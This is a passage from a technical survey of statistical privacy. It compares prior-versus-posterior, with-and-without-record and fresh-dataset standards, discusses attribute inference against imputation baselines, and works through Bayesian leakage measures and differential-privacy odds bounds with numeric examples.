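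The proof gives a general recipe for this. Suppose a hospital is about to publish the number of patients it treated, and nobody can predict the last two digits. An informant knows that the count is 48,317 and that Anna is 21. The informant adds 17 to 21 and tells the attacker "38". Before publication, this tip is useless, because every age from 0 to 99 fits some pair of final digits. After publication, the attacker subtracts 17 and gets 21. Until then, the last two digits hide Anna's age just as the masks do in secure aggregation.

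The argument assumes that the release is useful, meaning that readers reliably learn answers they could not have predicted. The theorem requires the unpredictability of these answers, in bits, to be at least three times the length of the secret, plus a margin. For a seven-bit secret such as an age, this means that no set of answers can have a prior probability above about one in two million. The argument also assumes that the data nearly always contain a secret worth exposing, that the release rarely exposes it without outside help, and that the attacker has the right outside information.

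The argument still holds when noise is added, as long as the release stays useful. The informant can use error-correcting codes to write a tip that works even if the attacker gets only approximate answers. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but any intended reader of a published statistic can be the attacker.

Dwork and Naor's theorem rules out a privacy guarantee that holds for every possible prior. It does not show that ordinary attackers have the side information its proof assumes, and Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is arguably contrived.

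### With and without one person's record

Ordinary research also fails the Dalenius standard. In the smoking example, an insurer learns from a study that smoking causes cancer and changes its beliefs about every smoker. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 US census, criticises comparisons between prior and posterior because they treat anything a reader learns as a privacy violation.

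Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, compare two posteriors instead. One uses the real mechanism. The other uses a hypothetical mechanism that first replaces person i's record with a fixed default value. Writing x₋ᵢ for the dataset after this replacement, the two posteriors are

$$P_0(x \mid r) \propto P(r \mid x)\,P(x), \qquad P_i(x \mid r) \propto P(r \mid x_{-i})\,P(x)$$

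Both posteriors start from the same prior, so any difference between them comes from the use of person i's record. The standard limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the two posteriors. This limit must hold for every prior, release and person. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that the standard is essentially equivalent to differential privacy when ε is small.

Suppose the insurer at first thinks that smokers have the same 5 percent chance of lung disease as everyone else. A study of 1,000 smokers then reports that exactly 200 have it. The insurer knows that Alice smokes and took part.

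| What the insurer knows about the other 999 | Alice's probability before the study | After, with her record | After, without her record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Every record | 20% | 0% or 100% | 20% |

In the first row, the insurer's belief changes a lot, but leaving Alice out would not have prevented the change. In the second row, the insurer already knows the disease rate among smokers, so the exact count reveals only Alice's own diagnosis. The two comparisons agree here, as they do in general for an informed attacker. The with-and-without standard has to hold for every prior, so the second row is enough to make the exact count fail it. A count with enough noise could pass while still letting the insurer learn about smoking.

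The comparison covers beliefs about everyone, including people whose records the mechanism never used. In the earlier example of two siblings, the first sibling's "yes" raised the attacker's estimate of the probability that the second carried the trait, before the second had answered. Leaving out the first sibling's record would undo that increase, while leaving out the second's would not, so the standard counts the increase as an effect of the first sibling's record.

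The limit applies to every possible release, which matters for a mechanism that picks one of 1,000 people at random and publishes that person's name and record. A standard that averages over possible releases might approve this mechanism, because each person has only a 0.1 percent chance of exposure. Kasiviswanathan and Smith reject it because every possible release exposes someone completely.

### The prior-only baseline

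Researchers usually measure a real attack by how many of its guesses are correct. That success rate means little without the prior-only baseline, which is the success rate of the best guess made without seeing the release. In the invented warfarin example, the attacker was right 78 percent of the time and the baseline was 60 percent, so the gain from the release was only 18 percentage points. *Bounding Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (Del Grosso, Pichler and colleagues, 2021) bounds this kind of gain by how much the model's parameters depend on the sensitive attribute.

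The baseline should use everything the attacker knows apart from the released output. Even without that output, an attacker who knows a patient's age and postcode can often infer an unknown attribute better than by guessing its most common value. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) traces how researchers came to recognise this. Work in the 1970s and early 1980s used no baseline, and two papers in 2014 used only the overall distribution of the unknown attribute. In a later comparison, that baseline made an attack look 22 percent more precise than guessing. Using records that were not in the released data as the baseline cut the apparent improvement to 3 percent.

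### Imputation or inference

Statisticians have long used imputation to fill gaps in survey data, predicting the missing values from the known ones. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested whether published attacks on models achieved more than imputation. In three of four tests, three of the older attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

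The main experiments used small neural networks, each trained on 50,000 records from either Texas hospital data or US census responses. The attacker knew all but one attribute of 10,000 training records and had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic (in the hospital data) or Asian (in the census data). Random picks would be right 28 percent of the time in the hospital data and 6 percent in the census data.

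The imputation attacker trained a separate network on other records from the same population and never saw the released model. The black-box attacker also used the released model's confidence in its predictions. The white-box attacker instead looked inside the model for the ten neurons whose activity best indicated the sensitive value. The table shows the percentage of the 100 picks that were right, by the number of other records the attacker had.

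| Data and attack | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: imputation only | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Hospital: imputation and black-box | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Hospital: imputation and white-box | 64 | 51 | 50 |
| Census: imputation only | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Census: imputation and black-box | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| Census: imputation and white-box | 87 | 85 | 73 |

With 5,000 records, the model added practically nothing. With fewer, white-box access helped a lot, especially on the census data. (Imputation on the census data did worse with 500 records than with 50, which more data should not cause, so the size of the gap at 500 may partly reflect a badly trained imputer.)

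The extra success seems to come from what the model learned about the population. When Jayaraman and Evans trained the hospital model with differential privacy at ε = 1, the white-box attack without imputation was right for 49 percent of its picks among training patients and 48 percent among other patients. Differential privacy had made the model almost equally revealing about both groups without making the attack less accurate. It also lowered the model's accuracy on new hospital patients from 46 to 30 percent.

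The researchers also looked at patients whom imputation would have missed but the white-box attack flagged. On average there were 76, of whom 39 were Hispanic. After the researchers removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, the attack still flagged 23 of them and newly exposed 11 others. Most of the 39 could not have protected themselves by withholding their records. Removal may have protected some of the other 16, but retraining on the full data might also have changed who was flagged.

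Two later papers give evidence that attribute inference is not always just imputation. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) studies artificial records that a data holder generates to resemble the real ones. Its test separates knowledge about individuals from knowledge about the population, and its attack determined a single person's secret attribute more accurately than population knowledge alone could allow. This also counts as a leak of the person's record under the with-and-without comparison.

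*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) distinguishes ideal from practical imputation. An ideal imputer has data that exactly match the target population, whereas a practical imputer's data may differ from it, particularly within small groups. In highly vulnerable groups, attacks on the model did better than practical imputation. The paper therefore proposes practical imputation as the baseline and ideal imputation as a further benchmark. An attack that beats only the practical imputer shows that the model is useful to a realistic attacker, but not that it exposes its training records, because the attacker may just have learned more about the population.

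### Convincing images

Attackers with a strong generative prior can produce a realistic picture from almost any release, like the plausible but wrong digits in Balle and colleagues' experiments. Suppose an attacker has a directory with photographs of 1,000 employees, one of whom was in the training data. From the release, the attacker learns only that this person wears glasses, as 100 of the employees do, and picks one of those 100 photographs. The picture is sharp, but every pixel came from the directory, and the chance that it shows the right person is only 1 percent, up from 0.1 percent before the release.

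If only one employee wears glasses, the attacker gets the right photograph every time. The release still supplies a single fact, but that fact is now enough to identify the person. The quality of the picture is the same whether one employee wears glasses or several do, so it is a poor guide to how much the release contributed. A better test is to compare how often the attacker finds the right person with and without the release.

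An attacker's reconstruction may match the training data exactly even if the release contributed nothing to it. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of images so likely to include the Mona Lisa that any large sample contains it. An attacker who "reconstructs" the Mona Lisa from a model has not shown that the model leaks. In another example, an attacker recovers Bob's picture to within 0.1 percent, but could easily have come within 0.11 percent without the release. The paper leaves open whether this should count as a successful reconstruction.

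### A fresh dataset as the baseline

To deal with such cases, Kaplan and colleagues check each reconstruction against a second dataset that the mechanism never used. A population is drawn at random from the attacker's prior over possible populations, and two datasets, S and T, are then drawn from that population. The mechanism runs only on S. The attacker sees the release and outputs a guess z. A mechanism is Bayesian extraction-safe if, for every attacker,

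$$P[z \text{ matches } S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[z \text{ matches } T] + \delta$$

What counts as a match depends on the harm. A match could be an exact copy of some record, or a copy with few errors. A guess based on general facts about the population should match T about as often as it matches S, so it does not count as extraction.

The definition separates extractable memorisation, where an attacker can get a record out of the model, from informational memorisation, where the model merely depends strongly on the particular records used to train it. For example, suppose each of 1,000 people gives 80 random yes/no answers, and the mechanism splits each person's answers into 40 pairs and publishes only whether the two answers in each pair agree. Membership inference is almost perfect, because someone who already has a complete record can check it against the release, and a random record would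 match by chance less than once in a billion tries. But each answer is still equally likely to be yes or no, so no attacker can expect to guess noticeably more than half of anyone's answers.

An attacker's outside information may include a long list of candidate records, with the real ones among them. The release then shows which candidates are real. Kaplan and colleagues question whether this is extraction, since the attacker already had the records.

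Their main results concern the average of n records with d yes/no attributes each. They use a prior in which the share of people with each attribute is itself random. Earlier researchers designed this prior to be especially hard to protect.

| Release | Attacker's side information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average | None | Safe |
| Exact average | All records but one | Unsafe |
| Noisy average | Anything | Safe, if records the attacker largely knew don't count |

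If there are enough attributes, an attacker in the first case has at most a small chance δ of producing a record that matches a real one on at least 96 percent of them. In the second case, the attacker subtracts the known records, as in the salary example.

The third result needs a rule for deciding what the attacker already knew. Kaplan and colleagues measure, in bits, how improbable the record was before and after the attacker received the side information. They count a reconstruction only if at least a set fraction of the original improbability remained afterward. They acknowledge that the rule's exact form is somewhat arbitrary.

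Under the same prior, useful averages with differential privacy require more than about √d records, ignoring constants, or roughly 100 records for 10,000 attributes. The noisy average does not need a dataset that grows this quickly, but its total ε grows with d because each attribute gets a fixed amount of protection. At ε = 0.1 per attribute, the total for 10,000 attributes would be 1,000, far too high for a meaningful guarantee against membership inference. An unknown record with 10,000 unpredictable attributes can still be safe from reconstruction, because the release removes only part of the uncertainty about it.

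The result also applies to a learning problem where earlier researchers had proved that any accurate solution must memorise in the informational sense. Kaplan and colleagues show that such a solution can still resist extraction. These theorems cover one family of priors and leave constants unspecified, so they don't show that any particular neural network is safe. They also don't cover harms that require no extraction. For example, an attacker who has two people's records might learn which of them took part in a study of a rare disease. This reveals a diagnosis, but the rule need not count it as reconstruction.

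### Three cases

Three cases help compare the standards. In the first, each record in a dataset has a 50 percent chance of being blank, and an attacker who has seen nothing guesses that the dataset contains a blank record. With ten records, the guess is right 99.9 percent of the time. In the second, an insurer applies the smoking study to a smoker who never took part. In the third, a random nine-digit account number appears once in a model's training data, and the model reproduces it.

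| Comparison | Blank record | Smoker outside the study | Account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior against prior | No leak | Leak | Leak |
| With and without the person's record | No leak | No leak | Leak |
| Real dataset against a fresh one | No leak | No leak | Leak |

Counting correct guesses would make the blank record look like a serious leak. All three comparisons avoid this mistake, because the attacker did equally well without the release and would do equally well against a fresh dataset. All three also count the account number as a leak, because the attacker's chance of guessing it would be one in a billion if that record were not in the training data.

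The smoker's case counts as a leak only under the comparison with the prior. The smoker has no record in the study to remove, and the insurer's new belief would fit smokers in a fresh sample just as well. The other two comparisons give different results for the release of paired answers. Using a person's record in that release greatly changes what an attacker can conclude, so it counts as a leak under the with-and-without comparison, but an attacker without side information still can't extract the record.

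The with-and-without comparison seems the best general test of whether a mechanism protects the people in its data, because it covers membership inference as well as reconstruction. The fresh-dataset comparison suits settings where membership is public and only the contents of the records need protecting.

### Harm without a leak

The smoker may still have to pay more for insurance. Jayaraman and Evans point out that a person harmed by an inference doesn't care whether it came from the training records or from the population. They also cite an earlier argument that a model creates a privacy risk if it allows more accurate guesses about individuals, whether or not they were in the training data. Bell and colleagues call the use of population knowledge against individuals a potentially serious threat that differential privacy cannot prevent.

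Several researchers who helped to develop differential privacy take the opposing view. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues discuss a method that predicts a person's ethnicity from their name and neighbourhood. If the person moves, the prediction may change even though their ethnicity has not. They conclude that the prediction describes a statistical relationship and is "not a privacy compromise, it is science".

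This argument is more convincing about where the inference comes from than about whether it does harm. A hospital that publishes a model may give an insurer population knowledge unavailable elsewhere, as the results with 50 records suggest. But stronger protection for each patient's record would not solve that problem. Jayaraman and Evans note that individuals can't prevent such inferences by withholding their data, so the remedies have to limit who can use the model or what it reveals about the population. For the smoker, a rule against using smoking to set premiums would also work, and researchers could still use the study to warn people about cancer.

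## Measures of how far the posterior moves from the prior

A data holder who wants to compare two mechanisms, or decide how much noise is enough, needs to measure how much a release changes an attacker's beliefs. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can differ on which of two releases reveals more. Most compare the posterior with the prior, so they also include what the attacker learns about the population, which need not count as a leak, as the previous section explained.

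### Three measures of one answer

The simplest measure looks for the largest change in any candidate's probability. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called it maximum Bayesian privacy:

$$\xi = \max_{x,\,r}\left|\log\frac{P(x\mid r)}{P(x)}\right|$$

Under a bound of ξ, no release can raise or lower a candidate's probability by more than a factor of e^ξ, so a larger ξ means less privacy. Information privacy, a measure from 2012, limits the same ratio of posterior to prior probability.

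Mutual information also uses this ratio, but averages its logarithm over every combination of data and release, weighted by how probable each combination is:

$$I = \sum_{x,\,r} P(x,r)\,\log_2\frac{P(x\mid r)}{P(x)}$$

The result, in bits, is the average reduction in the attacker's uncertainty.

Quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system's outputs reveal about its secret inputs, often measures leakage using the attacker's best guess of the secret. One of its measures divides the chance that the best guess is right after the attacker sees the release by the chance that it is right before.

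The next table applies all three measures to the two-coin version of randomised response, where a spoken answer is true with probability 3/4. The interviewer's prior probability that the true answer is yes is 0.10, or 0.40 after reading the clinic's leaked patient list.

| Measure | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum measure ξ | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Mutual information | 0.07 bits | 0.18 bits |
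| Growth in the best guess's success | 0.90 to 0.90, a factor of 1 | 0.60 to 0.75, a factor of 1.25 |

The maximum measure ranks the first case as the bigger leak, and the other two rank the second as bigger. The reason is easiest to see after rewriting the ratio with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(x\mid r)}{P(x)} = \frac{P(r\mid x)}{P(r)}$$

When the prior probability of a true yes is 0.10, the overall probability of a spoken "no" is 0.70, but someone with a true yes says "no" with probability only 0.25. A "no" therefore multiplies the probability of a true yes by 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, and the natural logarithm of that factor is −1.03. As a true yes becomes rarer, P("no") approaches 0.75 and the maximum measure approaches ln 3, or about 1.10. The maximum measure is lowest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when both answers are equally likely beforehand.

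This large change adds little to mutual information, because a true yes followed by a spoken "no" happens only 2.5 percent of the time. It adds nothing to the measure based on the attacker's best guess, because that guess stays "no" after either answer. Both of these measures are highest at a prior of 0.50, where the maximum measure is lowest.

The ranking also depends on what the attacker wants. Bell and colleagues point out that quantitative information flow can replace the rate of correct guesses with any other measure of gain, a generalisation called g-vulnerability. Suppose again that the interviewer's loss is 10 for missing a true yes and 1 for a false accusation. At a prior of 0.10, hearing the answer lowers the interviewer's average loss from 0.90 to 0.475. At 0.40, the answer leaks nothing useful to this attacker, because the best guess is "yes" whatever the respondent says, and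 the average loss stays at 0.60.

### An average that can hide the leak

Average Bayesian privacy, which Zhang and colleagues use in all three of their papers cited here, first averages the attacker's posteriors over the possible releases. It then compares the averaged posterior A with the prior B:

$$\epsilon_p = \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(A,B)}, \qquad \mathrm{JS}(A,B) = \tfrac12\sum_x A(x)\log\frac{A(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x B(x)\log\frac{B(x)}{M(x)}$$

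Here M is the distribution halfway between A and B, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The measure is 0 when A and B are the same and can't exceed √(ln 2), about 0.83. Zhang and colleagues chose JS because its square root behaves like an ordinary distance, which they need for their main theorem.

The measured leakage depends on how the average weights the releases. The obvious choice, weighting each release by the probability the attacker predicts for it, gives a leakage of zero. At a prior of 0.10, the interviewer expects a "yes" with probability 0.30, which would give a posterior of 0.25, and a "no" with probability 0.70, which would give 0.036. The averaged posterior is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.036 = 0.10, the same as the prior.

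The average posterior equals the prior under every mechanism, because $\sum_r P(r)\,P(x\mid r) = P(x)$. If respondents told the truth, the average would be 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10, and the measure would still be zero even though the interviewer learned everything.

The intended measure must therefore be something else, but the papers' definitions don't specify it. The 2022 definition averages over the distribution of a client's unprotected releases even when it describes an attacker who sees protected ones. Taken literally, this would make the leakage the same with or without protection. This is presumably a misprint, since the proof in the same paper and the definition in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues on privacy, utility and efficiency both use the protected distribution. The 2024 paper proposes estimating the measure by training many models on one given dataset, which suggests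 that the intended average is over the releases that the client's actual data would produce.

Under this reading the measure is no longer always zero:

| Prior | True answer | Averaged probability of a true yes | Average measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Yes | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| 0.10 | No | 0.089 | 0.013 |
| 0.40 | Yes | 0.545 | 0.103 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.303 | 0.072 |

With the data held fixed, the true candidate's posterior probability, averaged over possible releases, is never below its prior, and it equals the prior only if no release changes that probability. The measure can therefore detect a leak, but its value depends on the secret. If a respondent announced a leakage of 0.097 to an interviewer whose prior for yes was 0.10, the announcement would reveal that the true answer was yes. A data holder could avoid this by reporting only the largest value over all possible datasets.

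Mutual information avoids the problem by measuring the change in belief for each release and then averaging the changes, so they can't cancel.

Estimating the average measure for a real model is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest running a reconstruction attack repeatedly and using the share of attempts that recover a record as that record's posterior probability. The share could be low because the model reveals little or because the attack is weak. They also prove an upper limit on the average measure, which is √(ξ(e^ξ − 1)/2) if the attacker's prior is the one used to define ξ. At a prior of 0.10 the limit is 0.96, above the measure's maximum of 0.83. At 0.40 it is 0.69, several times the values in the table.

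### From local differential privacy to the maximum measure and back

The main theorem of the 2024 paper connects the maximum measure to local differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the attacker initially considers all candidates equally likely, a mechanism with local differential privacy at level ξ has maximum Bayesian privacy at level ξ, and one with maximum Bayesian privacy at level ξ has local differential privacy at level 2ξ.

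The assumption of a uniform prior isn't needed, although the paper suggests only that priors close to uniform could be handled in a similar way. Requiring a uniform prior would be a serious restriction, since a Bayesian measure is meant to account for what the attacker knows.

The denominator of Bayes' rule, P(r), is the average of the likelihoods P(r | x′), weighted by the prior. Under local differential privacy at level ξ, each of these likelihoods is within a factor of e^ξ of P(r | x), so P(r) is too, whatever the prior. The posterior divided by the prior equals P(r | x)/P(r) and therefore lies between e^−ξ and e^ξ, which proves the first half of the theorem.

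For the other direction, apply the same identity to two candidates and divide, so that P(r) cancels:

$$\frac{P(r\mid x)}{P(r\mid x')} = \frac{P(x\mid r)/P(x)}{P(x'\mid r)/P(x')} \le \frac{e^{\xi}}{e^{-\xi}} = e^{2\xi}$$

This half requires every candidate to have a positive prior probability, because the maximum measure doesn't limit how the mechanism treats a candidate the attacker has already ruled out. The factor of 2 is needed in general because the same release can multiply one candidate's probability by e^ξ and divide another's by e^ξ.

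Randomised response fits both halves. Its local ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. The maximum measures, 1.03 and 0.79, are both below ε, and doubling them gives 2.06 and 1.58, which are both above it.

Suppose the attacker is almost certain that x′ is the truth. Then P(r) is almost P(r | x′), and the factor by which the probability of another candidate x changes approaches the likelihood ratio P(r | x)/P(r | x′). So the local ε, which doesn't use a prior, is the highest value that the maximum measure can approach under any prior. A data holder who knows that the interviewer's prior is 0.40 can state the smaller figure of 0.79, but without that knowledge has to plan for 1.10.

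### The no-free-lunch theorem

Any measure of leakage raises the question of what it costs to reduce it. In *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, Zhang and colleagues set out to prove that a client can't reduce leakage indefinitely without making the shared model less useful. For a single client, the first part of their result is

$$C_1 \le \epsilon_p + \tfrac12\left(e^{2\xi}-1\right)\mathrm{TV}(P^O, P^S)$$

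The constant C₁ is the leakage without protection, by the average measure, and ε_p is the leakage that remains with protection. P^O and P^S are the distributions of the unprotected and protected releases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If protection barely changes the releases, TV is small and most of the original leakage must remain.

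The proof applies the triangle inequality to three possible attacker beliefs: the prior B, the averaged belief O after unprotected releases, and the averaged belief A after protected releases. The distance from O to B is C₁, which is at most the distance from O to A plus the distance from A to B. The distance from A to B is the remaining leakage ε_p. The proof uses the maximum measure to bound the distance from O to A. A candidate's posterior probability can differ between two releases by a factor of at most e^2ξ, so moving a small share of the probability from some releases to others can change the averaged belief by only a limited amount.

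The second part of the theorem replaces TV with the loss of utility:

$$C_1 \le \epsilon_p + C_2\,\epsilon_u$$

Here ε_u is the drop in the model's average performance, and C₂ is proportional to (e^2ξ − 1)/Δ. The theorem assumes that protection usually makes the model worse. Specifically, it requires a positive Δ such that the chance of the protected model performing within Δ of the best possible is at most half the total variation distance between the shared model's distributions with and without protection.

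The theorem's usefulness to a data holder depends on these constants. If the posterior is averaged over the attacker's own predicted releases, C₁ is zero and the inequality is trivially true. With the data held fixed, randomised response as the unprotected mechanism, a prior of 0.10 and a true answer of "yes", C₁ is 0.097 and the factor in front of TV is 3.42. The lower bound on leakage then falls to zero once further protection changes the probability of a reported "yes" by 2.8 percentage points.

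The factor grows exponentially with ξ, so the theorem is least informative about the most revealing releases, where attacks matter most. Suppose a release could raise the probability of one of 1,024 equally likely candidates to one half. Then ξ is at least ln 512, and the factor is over 131,000. Since C₁ can't exceed 0.83, the bound is useless unless TV is below about 6 in a million. If a release can rule out a candidate completely, as an exact gradient can, ξ is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

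The theorem also covers only an attacker who interprets a protected release as if it were unprotected, because the proof uses the same posterior for a given release in both cases. An attacker who knows the mechanism would interpret a protected release differently. Suppose a respondent replaces the two coins with a spinner that gives "yes" with probability 3/4 regardless of the truth. For someone with a true yes, the answers have the same distribution as before, so TV is zero and the theorem implies a leakage of at least 0.097. But an interviewer who knows about the spinner learns nothing from the answer, so the bound does not apply to them.

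Zhang and colleagues find that secret sharing methods, which split a secret among several parties, have no utility loss, so only the first inequality applies to them. They report a large utility loss for homomorphic encryption when the server lacks the key, because they measure how useful the encrypted model is to the server. Clients with the key could still decrypt the model and use it normally.

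In the follow-up, *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, Zhang and colleagues measure utility for parties who do have the key and add efficiency to the trade-off. Their revised theorem puts a lower bound on a weighted sum of leakage, lost utility and lost efficiency. It also assumes that protected messages usually take more communication or computation, which is plausible for encryption. The idea that protection must reduce utility or efficiency is sensible, but the theorem can't show that a mechanism is safe, because it gives only a minimum for the leakage.

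### Specifying what the attacker wants

If different attackers rank the same releases differently, the data holder could first decide which attacker to worry about. Two related proposals from 2026 do this.

Bell and colleagues have the data holder write down two losses, one for an honest statistician who wants to learn about the population and one for an attacker who wants to learn about the data. Each makes the best decision they can from the release. The data holder then picks the mechanism with the lowest value of

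$$R_A = R_B - \lambda R_E$$

where R_B is the statistician's average loss, R_E is the attacker's, and λ sets how much the data holder cares about privacy. By default, they choose λ so that publishing everything and publishing nothing score the same.

Their smallest example models a medical study in which the recorded outcome is itself the sensitive condition. One of two coins is chosen with equal probability, where one is fair and the other always lands tails. The data holder tosses the chosen coin once, and heads represents having the condition. The statistician wants to know which coin it was, and the attacker wants to know how it landed. The attacker loses 10 for guessing tails when the coin landed heads, and 1 for guessing heads when it landed tails. Without a release, the attacker therefore guesses heads and loses 0.75 on average.

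| Mechanism | Statistician's loss | Attacker's loss | Score (lower is better) | Local ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the toss | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | Infinite |
| Publish nothing | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Randomised response, false with probability 3/13 | 0.365 | 0.750 | 0.115 | 1.20 |
| Best possible mechanism | 0.325 | 0.750 | 0.075 | Infinite |

The randomised response in the third row is just noisy enough that the attacker still guesses heads after either answer. It therefore helps the statistician without reducing privacy as the data holder defines it.

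The mechanism in the last row does better still. It always reports tails as tails, but reports heads as heads 70 percent of the time and as tails otherwise, so a report of heads proves that the toss was heads. The release therefore exposes 70 percent of the people with the condition with certainty. The attacker's loss doesn't change, because this attacker was already treating everyone as if they had the condition. An employer who acts only when at least 90 percent sure would gain a great deal from the same release.

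Bell and colleagues acknowledge that, under their approach, high utility could in theory justify a large privacy leak, and that it is far from obvious how to choose the losses. They suggest adding up the losses of several attackers, or judging each mechanism by its worst result across a range of priors and losses. Either would help only if the data holder had considered the employer as a possible attacker.

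Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive Privacy*, use a stricter test. The data holder chooses a function that gives the amount of privacy left after each possible decision by the attacker. The attacker makes the decision that minimises it on average. Write S(Q, x) for the privacy left when the attacker's belief is Q and the true data are x. If the release changes the belief from Q to Q_r, the loss of privacy is S(Q, x) − S(Q_r, x). For a given prior and dataset, the mechanism is acceptable only if

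$$P\big[S(Q,x) - S(Q_r,x) \le \kappa \,\big|\, x\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where κ is the largest acceptable loss and δ is a small chance of exceeding it. According to Bell and colleagues, this has to hold for every possible dataset and every prior in a chosen family, so a good average can't make up for a bad result for one person.

In the salary example, suppose privacy is lost when the attacker names a range of width 10 that contains the true salary. Before the release, the attacker's best range is 45 to 55. That range already contains the salary of an employee who earns 50, so the release can't make things worse for them. For an employee who earns 70, the attacker's new range contains the true salary about 59 percent of the time, so the release fails the test for any reasonable δ. The attacker's average chance of success across all salaries rises from 38 to 74 percent, but this average doesn't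 show how much the effect differs between employees.

Bon and colleagues can also measure privacy by the negative logarithm of the probability that the attacker gives to the truth. The loss of privacy is then the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior. The maximum measure uses the same logarithm, but this measure counts only the true candidate, and only when its probability rises. At a prior of 0.10, the largest loss in randomised response is ln 2.5, or 0.92, when a person with a true yes says "yes". The maximum measure gives 1.03 because it also counts the case where that person says "no" and the interviewer's belief moves further from the truth. As the prior approaches zero, both figures approach ln 3, the mechanism's ε. Bon and colleagues prove that ordinary ε-differential privacy is a special case of their framework.

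### With or without a prior

Unlike differential privacy, these frameworks can assess a release that contains no noise. Bon and colleagues consider this important for official statistics, because agencies such as the US Census Bureau publish some totals exactly. In the example of the club that announced its members' average age, ε is infinite because changing one age by a year would make the announced average impossible. But for an attacker who knows nobody's age, the probability that Anna has any particular age rises by a factor of at most 1.5 and falls by a factor of at most 3. The maximum measure for her age is 1.11, almost the same as the ε of randomised response.

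That figure is reliable only if the assumed prior is accurate. If the attacker finds out the other two ages, the measure for Anna becomes infinite, and the club can't withdraw the announcement. A measure that needs no prior avoids this weakness, so it is safer for data that will stay sensitive for years, though it may require more noise.

A data holder can also use both kinds. Bell and colleagues suggest using their score to choose among mechanisms that already satisfy differential privacy. In the coin example, a limit of ε = 1.20 rules out the mechanism that exposes 70 percent of the people with the condition. Of the remaining mechanisms, the randomised response in the table has the best score. The limit raises the statistician's loss from 0.325 to 0.365. The employer who needs to be 90 percent sure can no longer act, because a report of heads now makes the condition only about 53 percent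 likely.

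## What differential privacy guarantees about the posterior

Differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio, so a data holder can promise something about an attacker's posterior without knowing the attacker's prior. The strength of the promise depends on what the attacker knows about the other records and what they are trying to find out.

### The odds bound

Suppose an informed attacker knows all the other records u and wants to know whether the target's record is z₁ or z₂. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

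$$\frac{P(z_1 \mid r,u)}{P(z_2 \mid r,u)} = \frac{P(z_1 \mid u)}{P(z_2 \mid u)} \times \frac{P(r \mid z_1,u)}{P(r \mid z_2,u)}$$

The two datasets in the last fraction differ only in the value of one record, so they are neighbours under the replace-one version of differential privacy, and the fraction lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The release can therefore raise or lower the attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^ε. This holds for every release and every prior, however much computing power the attacker has.

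Under the add-remove version, two datasets are neighbours if one contains a record that the other lacks. Replacing z₁ with z₂ then takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 under the first version and 7.4 under the second, so a data holder who quotes ε should also state which version they used.

With more than two candidates, the attacker can weigh one against all the rest. The likelihood of "the rest" is a weighted average of their separate likelihoods, so the replace-one limit still applies. For a candidate with prior probability p, it becomes

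$$P(z \mid r,u) \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} p}{1-p+e^{\varepsilon} p}$$

If the prior p is 0.10, the posterior can't exceed 0.11 at ε = 0.1, 0.23 at ε = 1 or 0.94 at ε = 5. Randomised response has ε = ln 3, so the limit is 0.25, which is the interviewer's probability after hearing "yes".

The approximate form lets rare releases break this limit. The earlier mechanism that publishes the full record of one random person out of 1,000 satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, because changing someone's record makes no difference unless the mechanism picks that person. A δ of one divided by the number of records is therefore too large to rule out full exposure. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that the guarantee is meaningful when δ is below about ε² divided by the number of records, which is 0.00001 for ε = 0.1 and 1,000 people.

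### Correlated records

The odds bound can fail if the other records are correlated with the target's and the attacker doesn't know them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised the best-known objection of this kind. In an example from *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025), a database contains 10,000 cancer patients if Bob's sensitive attribute is 1, 20,000 if it is 2, and so on. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 changes the published count by about 10 on average, so anyone who knows the pattern can infer Bob's attribute from the count.

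The attacker has to average P(r | z, u) over the other records u, weighted by P(u | z). Differential privacy limits how much the first factor depends on Bob's record z, but the second can depend on z as strongly as the records are correlated. If a change in z goes along with changes in k records in total, the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(kε). An informed attacker, who knows u, would gain little from the release, but only because u would already have revealed Bob's attribute.

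*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes three ways to isolate what the release reveals about an individual: assuming an informed attacker, assuming that people's records are independent, or comparing the attacker's posterior with the one they would have reached without the person's data. Swanberg and colleagues assume independence, which they call a fundamental modelling requirement of differential privacy itself.

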